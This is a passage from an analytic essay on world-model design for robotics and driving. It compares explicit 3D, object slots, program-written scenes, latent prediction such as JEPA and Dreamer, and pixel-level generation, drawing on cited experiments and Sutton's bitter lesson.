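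This is a good answer to the objection that 3D is just somebody's theory, but measurements differ in how much they depend on assumptions. A laser scanner times the return of light from a surface, whereas software that reconstructs a room from a few photographs usually has to assume that nothing moved between them, and it makes errors on mirrors and glass. The pose errors that may have held back the systems in Wang and colleagues' test came from this kind of software. A measurement can also leave out something that matters, as a perfect record of a bowling ball's shape leaves out its weight.

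Sridhar also thinks 3D data may teach a model more per example. These are his figures, with the task that each system performs:

| System | Task | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | Generate a 3D object | Under 1 million 3D assets |
| DUSt3R and VGGT | Work out a scene's geometry from photographs | 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds |
| A model for CT scans | Interpret medical scans | 150,000 scans |
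| DreamDojo | Predict what will happen as a robot acts | 44,000 hours of video |
| Image generators | Generate pictures of anything | Billions of images |

The 3D systems used fewer examples, but this doesn't show that 3D is more data-efficient, because the systems do different things. TRELLIS generates one static object at a time. DreamDojo has to predict how cluttered scenes change when a robot touches them, which would probably take more data with any representation.

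Hours of video and numbers of 3D assets aren't comparable units either. At 30 frames a second, 44,000 hours of video come to about 4.8 billion frames, but most frames are nearly identical to the one before. A single 3D asset contains every view of an object, so rendering a million assets from 150 directions each would produce 150 million different images. As Sridhar notes, some of the 3D systems, DUSt3R and VGGT, also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images. And the training set may contain under a million assets because good ones are scarce, so its size doesn't show how much data was needed.

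Wang and colleagues measured the data efficiency of explicit 3D models inside a network by training systems on the same task with different amounts of data. NoPoSplat, which builds an explicit 3D model, was as accurate with 1,202 scenes as PT-LVSM would be with roughly 28,000, based on interpolation between PT-LVSM's measured results. The saving is 23-fold against PT-LVSM and about sixfold against UP-LVSM. Explicit 3D can therefore save a lot of data in view synthesis when data is scarce, but the saving disappears as data grows. Sridhar's claim is about 3D as training data, which this experiment didn't vary, and he says the claim needs further quantification.

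VGGT shows why a network's design and its training data have to be considered separately. The thesis-style survey *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a concrete instance of the bitter lesson in 3D, because a largely ordinary transformer learned from massive 3D datasets to do work that once seemed to need specialised designs. Sridhar cites the same system as a success for 3D data. Both are right, since VGGT has little geometry built into its network but learned from data that contains a great deal of it.

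His other objection is that video from a single camera, however much of it there is, doesn't capture how fingers press and slide on an object. He argues that robots with hands as capable as an ape's may need 3D recordings, simulation and touch. If the video doesn't contain the information about contact, this is a floor in the sense used earlier, and more video won't lower it. But the missing information might be touch instead of 3D structure, and a robot can record touch without representing anything in three dimensions.

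### Objects that a network finds for itself

A designer who wants a system to use objects can leave it to the network to decide what the objects are. The usual method is slot attention, which dates from 2020. It gives the network a small number of vectors, called slots, and makes them compete for the parts of an image. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, use a version that works as follows:

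1. An encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector. Each slot starts with a different vector.
2. The network scores how well each patch matches each slot and converts the scores into shares. The share of patch $n$ that goes to slot $j$ is
$$\alpha_{n,j} = \frac{\exp\left(k_n \cdot q_j / \tau\sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(k_n \cdot q_l / \tau\sqrt{D}\right)}$$
where $k_n$ and $q_j$ are learned transformations of the patch's and the slot's vectors, $D$ is their length, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the slots compete. A patch's shares add up to 1, so one slot can gain only if others lose.
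3. Each slot takes an average over all the patches, weighted by its shares:
$$u_j = \frac{\sum_n \alpha_{n,j}\,v_n}{\sum_n \alpha_{n,j}}$$
where $v_n$ is another learned transformation of the patch.
4. A small network uses this average to update the slot, and the process returns to step 2 for a few more rounds.

Suppose a patch shows part of a bowling ball, and its scaled scores are 2 for slot A and 0 for slot B. Slot A gets 88% of the patch and slot B gets 12%. If slot A also gets the larger share of most of the ball's other patches, its vector moves towards their average. In the next round, its score for the first patch might be 4, which raises its share to 98%.

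None of this guarantees that a slot holds exactly one object. During training, the network has to rebuild all the patches from the slots. Because there are far fewer slots than patches, it rebuilds them best when each slot covers patches that resemble one another. Often these belong to one object, but a slot can merge two similar pins or take only half of a large ball. People choose the number of slots and the rule that slots compete, and the network learns everything else.

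Segmentation networks trained on many images with outlined objects are now a strong alternative to slot methods for separating objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on artificial scenes of 3D-scanned objects, scoring how closely the best mask covered each object on a scale from 0 to 100. In scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method scored 29.9, even though its developers had tuned it on such scenes. Two segmentation networks that had never trained on such scenes scored 63.8 and 69.7.

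This result favors data over a clever mechanism, but it only partly supports the bitter lesson. The segmenter that scored 63.8 learned from only 151,000 images, which were valuable because they came with outlines of the objects. The slot methods had to work without outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues used masks to classify objects against misleading backgrounds and got better results with a segmenter's masks than with slots, 78.5% against 71.5% on one test. But choosing the right mask from all those in an image remained difficult, so finding objects is only part of the task. More recent work, such as *Beyond the Encoder* (2026), studies the object representations that form inside segmenters instead of using only their output masks.

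Slots might still help a system reason about objects once it has found them. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having networks answer questions about pictures that combine familiar properties in new ways. For instance, a network that has seen red cubes and blue spheres has to answer questions about a blue cube. The networks received each picture either as 256 patch vectors from a standard vision encoder or as 7 slots made from the same vectors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the one artificial world, out of three, where slots helped most.

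| Network that answers | Variety of objects in training | Patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | High | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| 2 layers | Medium | 58.8 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers | Low | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | High | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 5 layers | Medium | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 5 layers | Low | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots performed much better than patches with a small network, but patches performed better with a larger network and varied training data. In the other two worlds, the slots' advantage was never more than 1.6 points. Kapl and colleagues also varied the number of training images and found that patches caught up only when data was plentiful and varied. They conclude that slots help when data, variety or computation is limited. This is almost exactly Sutton's point that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, although here patches, the more general method, needed only three more layers to catch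 up.

### Slots in world models

Slots also reduce the computation needed for planning. A robot that plans with a world model has to predict many possible futures, and each prediction takes less computation when the description of the scene is shorter. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T, a block-pushing task. A model that used patches needed 75,264 numbers per frame and succeeded in 91.3% of attempts. A model that used slots needed only 768, about 1% as many, but its success rate was 60.7%.

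Most of the loss came from how the model was trained rather than from the slots themselves. Predicting all the slots jointly raised success to 76.0%. The researchers then hid one object's recent history during training, apart from its starting state, so that the model had to infer it from everything else. If the T's movement is hidden, for example, the model has to infer it from the pusher's movement and can't just assume that each object carries on as before. Hiding this history raised success to 88.7%. Planning 50 attempts took 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for the patch model.

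The masking trick doesn't always help, however. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports follow-up experiments in which the model didn't receive the robot's position as a separate input. Without that input, hiding objects made planning on Push-T worse with both slot encoders tested and gave no clear benefit on a second task, moving a cube.

Wen and colleagues report a much bigger gain from representing objects, on a simulated robot arm. Their system keeps the slots fixed and predicts only where each one will appear in the image. It completed 93 of 108 tasks (86.1%), while a standard patch-based model completed 35.2%, and the same model with their new predictor completed 58.3%. The slot system did better with only pictures of the goal, even though the patch-based models received the target's true position until the arm was within 30 centimetres of it.

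Part of the reason is that objects let the planner measure progress. Suppose the goal picture shows a mug at the far end of a table. Comparing it with the current picture patch by patch gives the same number of wrong patches whether the mug is 20 or 40 centimetres from its place, so the planner can't rank the two positions. With slots, the system can match the mug across the two pictures and calculate how far its mask has to move. Removing this distance measure lowered success on Push-T from 92% to 82%.

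Slots weren't essential for Push-T, though. In the same comparison, Maes and colleagues' system, which describes the whole scene in one learned vector, succeeded in 88% of its 50 attempts, only two fewer successes than the slot system. The slot system's lead was much larger when the block had a shape that neither system had seen in training (58% to 30%), which suggests that representing objects helps most in unfamiliar situations. But both slot studies compared finished systems at a single scale, so we don't know whether a patch-based model with a hundred times more robot data would close the gap.

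### Objects that a program writes down

Moonlake represents objects much more explicitly than slots do, since a slot is a vector whose meaning nobody specified. In Moonlake's worlds, things such as a ball, ten pins and a score each have a name and a value. The company's reasoning model writes these as code and settings for a physics engine, which calculates what happens to them. Then a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, redraws the engine's plain graphics in a realistic or any other style. Sun told Latent Space that the diffusion model should preserve the state of the world and change only its appearance.

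The division has practical advantages. The goldfish problem doesn't arise for anything in the engine's stored state, so fallen pins stay down when the player looks away. A designer who wants weaker gravity can change one number, which is much easier than retraining a video model trained mostly on normal gravity. The renderer can also respond to the state. In one of Sun's examples, once a player collects ten apples, their bullets turn into apples.

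The weaknesses come from the same design. Sun said that realistic images are harder to achieve this way, which is why the company needs the second model, and that the reasoning model needs more data. The system also can't produce anything the engine can't simulate unless someone adds another tool. "Writing actual physics simulators is incredibly complicated and realistically, it just doesn't work," Sitzmann told Woods. That is too strong for bowling, since game engines have handled rigid balls and pins well for years, but it is much more plausible for wet cloth, food or a hand closing around a sponge.

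Moonlake's case rests on demonstrations. The company has shown bowling, multiplayer games and restyled graphics, and the podcast's hosts saw users building a wide range of worlds at a game developer conference. These demonstrations show that the system can produce playable worlds, but not how often it fails, how it compares with a programmer using an ordinary coding assistant, or whether a robot trained in its worlds does better in a real room.

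When the hosts asked about evaluation, Sun named two sensible measures: how long people spend in a world, and how well a robot trained there copes in its real environment. He gave no results for either. He also said that synthetic data he had worked on at Nvidia proved as useful as real data for training models on several media. That supports the general idea of simulated training, but it isn't a test of Moonlake's system. Moonlake's worlds are ambitious, but they lack even the modest measured results that the slot systems have on small tasks.

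### Driving and the need to check

Companies have used both approaches in self-driving cars on public roads. In late 2025, Waymo described a system whose parts exchange learned vectors and are trained together, so that driving errors can be used to adjust perception too. The system also produces a structured description of the scene, including other road users, their properties and the road layout. Waymo uses this description to check planned movements, run simulations and evaluate the system's driving.

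Tesla's account from the same period places more emphasis on a single network that converts camera images and other sensor readings into steering and speed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, argued that any fixed boundary between perception and planning loses information, and that it's hard to write rules for every situation on the road. He presented this design as consistent with the bitter lesson. But he also said the network can produce readable outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space or an explanation in words.

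The two companies' approaches are therefore more similar than the usual contrast between modular and end-to-end driving suggests. Both train large networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions, and both can produce a description that people can read, but they differ in how much they rely on it. Their safety records would be a poor way to decide which approach to representation is better, because Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, and the two fleets have driven in different places with different amounts of human supervision.

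Research on driving simulators gives some support for leaving out explicit 3D structure. *RAYNOVA* (2026) describes a model that generates multi-camera driving video without a point cloud or a radiance field. When the researchers moved the virtual cameras by one, two or four metres, video quality dropped only slightly and stayed better than that of earlier systems. But the model still encodes the relative positions of the cameras' rays, much as Kim and colleagues' does, so explicit models of the scene seem easier to remove than camera geometry.

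Safety checking adds an argument for objects that has nothing to do with saving data or computation. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second, about 54 kilometres an hour, and its object list has a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 7.5 + 18.75 \approx 26 \text{ metres.}$$

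A short program can do this calculation many times a second and reject any plan that leaves too little room. Engineers can test the program separately from the network, and after a crash investigators can see whether the car had detected the pedestrian at all. Nobody can write such a check for a vector of unnamed numbers without first training another network to interpret it. Cheaper chips don't weaken this argument, because people's ability to verify what the system is doing would still be scarce.

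But the check depends on the list being complete and correct. If the pedestrian is missing from it, the program approves a dangerous plan. A readable entry can also be wrong, as when a network classified Brooks's taped stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A second sensor with its own detector can catch some of these mistakes if the two don't fail in the same situations.

The argument also allows a network to plan from everything its cameras record and produce the object list as an extra output, so the planner can use detail that the list would discard. But the plan may then depend on something that isn't in the list, or fail to account for a pedestrian the list includes. A planner that uses only the list avoids this mismatch, but it can't react to anything the list leaves out.

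## Latent states against pixels

A designer who writes an object list has to guess what a planner will need. With a learned latent state, the network learns what to keep, but people still make some choices before training starts, and the network may learn to ignore something that matters. The podcast host swyx had such systems in mind when he asked Moonlake why machines shouldn't choose their own abstractions. They look like the natural choice for anyone who accepts Sutton's argument, since they leave the search for an abstraction to learning.

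### How joint-embedding prediction works

A JEPA predicts the vector that an encoder network would produce for something the predictor can't see. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video, which trains as follows:

1. The system cuts a short video into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
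3. A second encoder turns the complete video into vectors, which serve as targets. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights.
4. A predictor takes the vectors of the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones, and predicts the targets for the hidden blocks.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

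Here $x$ is the visible part of the video, $y$ the complete video and $\Delta$ the hidden positions. $E$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ its running average and $P$ the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences.

The target is also the output of a network, so the vectors can collapse to a constant. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a latent loss alone can't rule this out. If the encoder gives every image the same vector $c$, and the predictor always returns $c$, the loss is $\|c - c\| = 0$, the lowest possible value, even though the network has learned nothing.

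In V-JEPA 2, training never adjusts the target encoder directly, so it can't reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. This works in practice, but the constant solution still has a loss of zero, and Maes and colleagues note that the theory of why training avoids it is limited. Their own method penalises the constant solution by favouring vectors that form a bell-shaped cloud. It projects a batch of vectors onto 1,024 random directions and adds a penalty based on how far the numbers along each direction are from a standard bell curve. Identical vectors produce a single spike along every direction, so their penalty is large.

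Training a network on videos with parts hidden teaches it nothing about actions. Assran and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor takes the encoder's vectors for the current frame and the robot's action, and predicts the vectors for the next frame. This partly answers Manning's complaint that internet videos don't record anyone's actions, because the encoder can learn from such videos and only the predictor has to be trained on recorded actions.

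### What people still choose

| Choice | V-JEPA 2 | Maes and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Hidden blocks of a video | The next image, given an action |
| Defence against collapse | Running-average copy of the encoder | Bell-shaped cloud of vectors |
| Size of the latent state | One vector per block | 192 numbers per image |
| Training data | 22 million videos and images, partly filtered | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task |

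Some of these settings can vary widely with little effect. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues found that success dropped when the vector had fewer than about 184 numbers but barely changed above that. Success also stayed above 80% when they varied the weight of the anti-collapse term across a twentyfold range.

The shape of the distribution is a more substantial assumption. Maes and colleagues' system did worse than two rivals in Two-Room, the simplest of their four worlds, where a dot has to pass through a door. Two numbers describe the dot's position, and Maes and colleagues suspect that spreading such simple data over 192 dimensions damages the representation. Other researchers are still looking for a better rule for the distribution's shape, which is the main subject of *QQWorld* (2026).

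People also chose V-JEPA 2's training videos. Assran and colleagues filtered a large collection of YouTube videos to resemble four standard datasets, all of which they also used to test the model, though they excluded the test videos themselves. In a separate comparison, the filter raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, roughly as much as enlarging the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters. This is an example of Rogers's loophole, in which human knowledge enters through the data.

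The training objective determines which details the encoder drops, so nobody has to list them by hand. Training pushes the encoder to drop whatever the predictor can't predict, while the defence against collapse keeps the vectors varied. These assumptions are much more general than a hand-written list of objects, such as ten pins and a ball, and a team can change them by retraining.

### Unpredictable details and unimportant ones

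LeCun's case for JEPA starts from the claim that most of what a camera records can't be predicted and isn't worth predicting. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to place each blade of grass. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares the search for a better representation to astronomers' switch to a Sun-centred model. Some planets occasionally seem to move backwards when seen from Earth, which is hard to describe with simple rules, but the Sun-centred model made the reason obvious.

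In a film of a bowling alley, most pixels show the floor, the walls and perhaps some spectators. A loss that counts every pixel equally gives the ball very little weight, so a small model may use most of its capacity on things that have no effect on the score. This part of LeCun's argument is convincing.

But some unpredictable things are important. The last pin may wobble for a second before it falls or settles, and the score depends on which happens. Xing and colleagues point out that a JEPA predicts one outcome and gives no probabilities. If the pin is equally likely to fall or stand, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between the two, which describes neither. Training can also reduce the error by making the encoder less sensitive to the pin, because the objective doesn't distinguish important unpredictable details from unimportant ones like the grass.

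LeCun's other objection, that nobody can usefully give a probability to every possible frame, is easier to answer. Diffusion models avoid the problem by generating sample images without calculating how likely each one is. Another approach is to predict one pixel at a time:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each pixel $x_i$ has a limited number of possible colours, so the model can give each colour a probability, as a language model does with tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the colours that the pixels have gives the probability of the whole image. The distribution therefore exists, but calculating it takes a huge amount of computation for all but small images. This objection is weaker than LeCun's, and Sutton would expect it to fade as computation gets cheaper.

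### Dreamer and the case for pixels in the loss

The Dreamer agents use both latent states and pixels. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces them and their predecessor PlaNet to a design that turns images into compact states and predicts how those states change. In DreamerV3, a decoder also has to rebuild each image from its state, so pixels influence what the state contains. Another part of the network predicts the reward. The agent then practises on imagined sequences of states without generating images.

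The boundary between the two approaches is blurred. Maes and colleagues list Dreamer 4, a 2025 version that models Minecraft, both among the models that generate observations and among the agents that learn inside a model's latent space.

Xing and colleagues think world models should keep pixels in the loss but needn't operate in them. Training a model to reconstruct the next image prevents its encoder from collapsing to a constant, since one vector can't produce two different images. They also argue that a latent loss can miss mistakes that a pixel loss would catch. For example, if an encoder leaves out a bowling ball's finger holes, a model can predict every latent state perfectly and still be wrong about the ball's spin.

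They state this as a theorem. If encoding a decoded state gives back nearly the same state, with an error of at most $\epsilon$, then

$$L_{\text{latent}} \le L_{\text{pixel}} + \epsilon$$

so a low latent loss doesn't guarantee a low pixel loss. The inequality needs a further condition, that the encoder doesn't stretch distances. An encoder that multiplies every pixel by ten, paired with a decoder that divides by ten, satisfies the theorem's assumption with no error at all, but its latent loss is ten times its pixel loss. The underlying point about missed mistakes still holds, because it needs only an encoder that drops something. But LeCun wants the encoder to drop things. The theorem can't settle whether it drops the right ones.

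In a small experiment, Maes and colleagues added a decoder and a reconstruction loss to their system, and success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied between training runs, by about 3 points without the decoder and 7.5 with it. The researchers suggest that reconstruction filled the vector with visual detail that control doesn't need.

Another of their tests supports Xing and colleagues' worry. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, Maes and colleagues tried to recover physical quantities from the latent vector. They recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly but its rotation about the vertical axis poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.92 for a rival system, DINO-WM. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, trained on more than 100 million images without reconstructing pixels, so leaving pixels out of the loss doesn't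 by itself make an encoder lose the rotation. Maes and colleagues' smaller system had seen far less data, and it had to fit the whole scene into one vector, while DINO-WM kept many.

### Tests on robot planning

To plan with a latent state, a system encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. Maes and colleagues' planner tries 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the best 30 and samples new sequences near them. On Push-T it repeats this up to 30 times, so making one plan can mean predicting the results of up to 9,000 sequences. Because the latent states are short vectors, planning still took less than a second, 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. The system succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 92% for DINO-WM.

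Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. It could grasp and move unfamiliar objects when given pictures of the intermediate goals. That is impressive after 62 hours of robot recordings, although people supplied the goals.

Song, Gu and colleagues compared more systems under shared conditions in *LaLa-World* (2026). They trained the existing systems separately for each domain, without rewards. The table shows success rates in percent.

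| System | How it learned its representation | Push-T | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Partly by reconstruction, from task data | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| Maes and colleagues' system | Latent prediction, from task data | 59.4 | 28.1 |
| DINO-WM | Frozen encoder trained on large image collections | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| JEPA-WMs | Frozen encoder trained on large image collections | 68.8 | 64.6 |
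| LaLa-World | Frozen encoder, one predictor for all domains | 81.2 | 72.1 |

DreamerV3 and Maes and colleagues' system performed equally well on average, within the margin of error, although DreamerV3 normally learns from rewards and had none here. The systems with pretrained encoders did about twice as well as either. At this scale, the amount of data used to train the encoder seems to matter more than whether a system reconstructs pixels, as Sutton would expect.

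The success rates depend heavily on the test. Maes and colleagues' system scored 96% on Push-T in their own paper, 88% in Wen and colleagues' comparison and 59% in the LaLa-World paper. Maes also co-wrote the LaLa-World paper, so a careless reproduction is unlikely to explain the lower score.

LaLa-World describes actions in English phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one predictor can learn from robots with different controls and from captioned videos. Adding images and video raised its average score from 59.3 to 61.6 on a wider set of tasks. The system still relies on human language to describe what changes, but not to represent the scene.

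Song and colleagues also compared LaLa-World with a diffusion model called RAEv2. Both models had about 800 million parameters, the same training data and the same frozen encoder. Within 12 hours on eight GPUs, LaLa-World reached 59.4% and RAEv2 reached 48.0%. LaLa-World also planned 13.9 times faster than RAEv2 did with five denoising steps per prediction. More steps might have helped RAEv2, but testing it with 50 would have taken about 25 days.

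The comparison between LaLa-World and RAEv2 tests two ways of predicting the same latent state, in one pass or by removing noise in steps. The paper presents it as a test of latent against generative models, but RAEv2 generates the encoder's vectors, not raw pixels. The two also had different starting points, since LaLa-World's predictor began as a language model and RAEv2 as an image generator.

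Song and colleagues test video prediction more fairly by comparing LaLa-World with Cosmos Policy, which starts from a video generator and learns to output robot actions along with future frames. They adapted LaLa-World in the same way. It succeeded in 97.7% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 97.3% for Cosmos Policy. In RoboCasa's simulated kitchens, the success rates were 57.3% and 56.0%. Pretraining improved both kinds of model by 2 to 4 points. The latent model, LaLa-World, ran about five times faster, so its clear advantage was in computation, which will matter less as chips get cheaper.

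However, a model that predicts images well can still plan badly. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a navigation test in which one such model chose worse actions than any of the alternatives. Its images looked plausible but probably didn't preserve distances accurately enough.

This makes systems such as Google's Genie 3 hard to place. Google emphasises how long its generated worlds stay consistent, while robotics researchers report how often a plan succeeds. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that many results cannot be compared because of this difference between fields. The systems also serve different purposes. Someone exploring a Genie 3 world needs to see it, whereas Maes and colleagues had to train a separate decoder just to look at their system's predictions.

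### A limit that better prediction doesn't remove

Planning can also fail because of the rule for choosing between imagined futures. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested five frozen encoders on simulated robot tasks. The encoders included V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and VideoMAEv2, which was trained to reconstruct pixels.

When the planner predicted five steps ahead, it could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones only if the target was five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but didn't extend the planner's reliable range. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most consistent of the five encoders, but the encoders also differed in training data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of predicting latent states.

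Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and used the true distances from the hand and objects to the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so better prediction would hardly have helped.

Scoring actions by their distance to the target assumes that a good action always brings the scene closer to it. But a gripper may have to move away from the goal to get behind an object before pushing it. A planner that imagines only a short sequence of actions can score this necessary detour as a mistake. People chose this rule, and it fails in such cases even when the state contains everything relevant.

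For distant goals, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned once with five-step predictions. Replanning raised this to 30%, and predicting all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Intermediate goals taken from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Longer predictions mostly require more computation, so they fit Sutton's advice well. The expert's goals helped more, but they reintroduce the kind of human help that Sutton wants agents to do without. A Dreamer agent avoids the distance rule by learning to estimate future reward, but it needs a reward to learn from.

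### When raw pixels become affordable

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computation a model needs if it predicts images one pixel at a time. In 105 runs, they trained transformers of various sizes on images of 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 pixels. To measure what a model had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

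The scaling was predictable. From the smaller runs, they forecast 46.39% accuracy for a larger one of $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and it reached 46.41%. But pixels were an inefficient way to learn. The best ratio of training units to parameters was over 400 for pixels, compared with about 20 for text tokens, because one pixel carries so little meaning. These are their projections for larger budgets:

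| Training FLOPs | 16 by 16 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels | 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 43.1% | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| $10^{23}$ | 48.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| $10^{24}$ | 54.4% | 79.0% | 84.9% |

Shrinking a picture is a simple built-in abstraction, and here it behaves as Sutton predicts. Extrapolated backwards, the trends for the two larger sizes meet at equal accuracy at about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. With less compute, the smaller of the two would do better because the model can process more pictures, while with more compute the larger pulls ahead by a growing margin.

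Yan and colleagues conclude that modelling images pixel by pixel could become feasible within five years if training computation keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, going from their largest run to $10^{24}$ FLOPs would take 4.9 to 5.7 years. Epoch AI's more recent figure for growth is fivefold a year, the top of that range. The largest language models have already used more than $10^{24}$ FLOPs, so a rich company could pay for such a run today, but it has little reason to. Two established methods, MAE and DINO, reach comparable accuracy with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times less computation.

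MAE also reconstructs images, but it works on patches instead of single pixels, so much of the computation comes from the size of the units rather than from having pixels in the loss. Tong and colleagues' 2026 results with raw pixels as input are also encouraging.

The projection is uncertain because it extends the measured trend nearly 3,000-fold and assumes that accuracy keeps rising by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in computation. For the largest images, accuracy would pass 100% at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, so the trend must eventually flatten. Even those images are tiny. One Push-T image has 12 times as many pixels, and a five-second video at the Push-T size has 7.5 million pixels. Five years is a reasonable guess for recognising small images, but it is weak evidence of when a robot could plan by predicting raw video.

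For ordinary images, data is less scarce than computation. The projected run at $10^{24}$ FLOPs needs about half a billion images, and the researchers already had 300 million. Manning defends abstraction partly because it saves data, so this strengthens Sutton's argument for images, although recordings of robots are much harder to get.

### A state for which task?

Maes and colleagues found that their model's prediction errors rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to a new place, but a sudden change of colour had a much weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Ignoring colour makes sense when the task is to push a block into position, but a model that ignores it can't sort blocks by colour.

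*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* argues more generally that a state is good if it keeps what its task requires and discards what gets in the way, so more information doesn't automatically make it better. Models such as MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, are at one extreme because they keep only what they need to predict rewards and choose actions. Such a state could predict a bowling score well but be useless to a robot that has to pick up the fallen pins.

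Good prediction also does not guarantee good control. Two situations can lead to nearly the same pictures but very different rewards, for instance when a small warning light is on in only one of them. A state that merges the two will predict most of the picture correctly and still lead to the wrong action. In principle, a system that tracked the exact probability of every possible state of the world would have enough information for any goal, so it would not need to choose a task. Real systems can't do this, so they have to leave something out.

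The choice also affects whether people can check the system. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a latent state may contain everything required for its training objective but lack the physical quantities a person would use to judge a prediction. If the state omits a gripper's rotation, an engineer can't use the state to keep the gripper from turning too far.

More computation should make these trade-offs less severe. According to *Latent State Design*, reconstruction helps when a task needs accurate geometry, and hurts when a model uses limited capacity on details that don't affect any action. Maes and colleagues' model had only 15 million parameters, so the decoder may have hurt performance because the model couldn't represent both the block and the background well. They didn't test larger models. If the ten-point penalty shrank as the models grew, discarding pixels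 would be a way to save computation. If it stayed the same, LeCun would have better evidence that most pixels aren't worth modelling at any scale.
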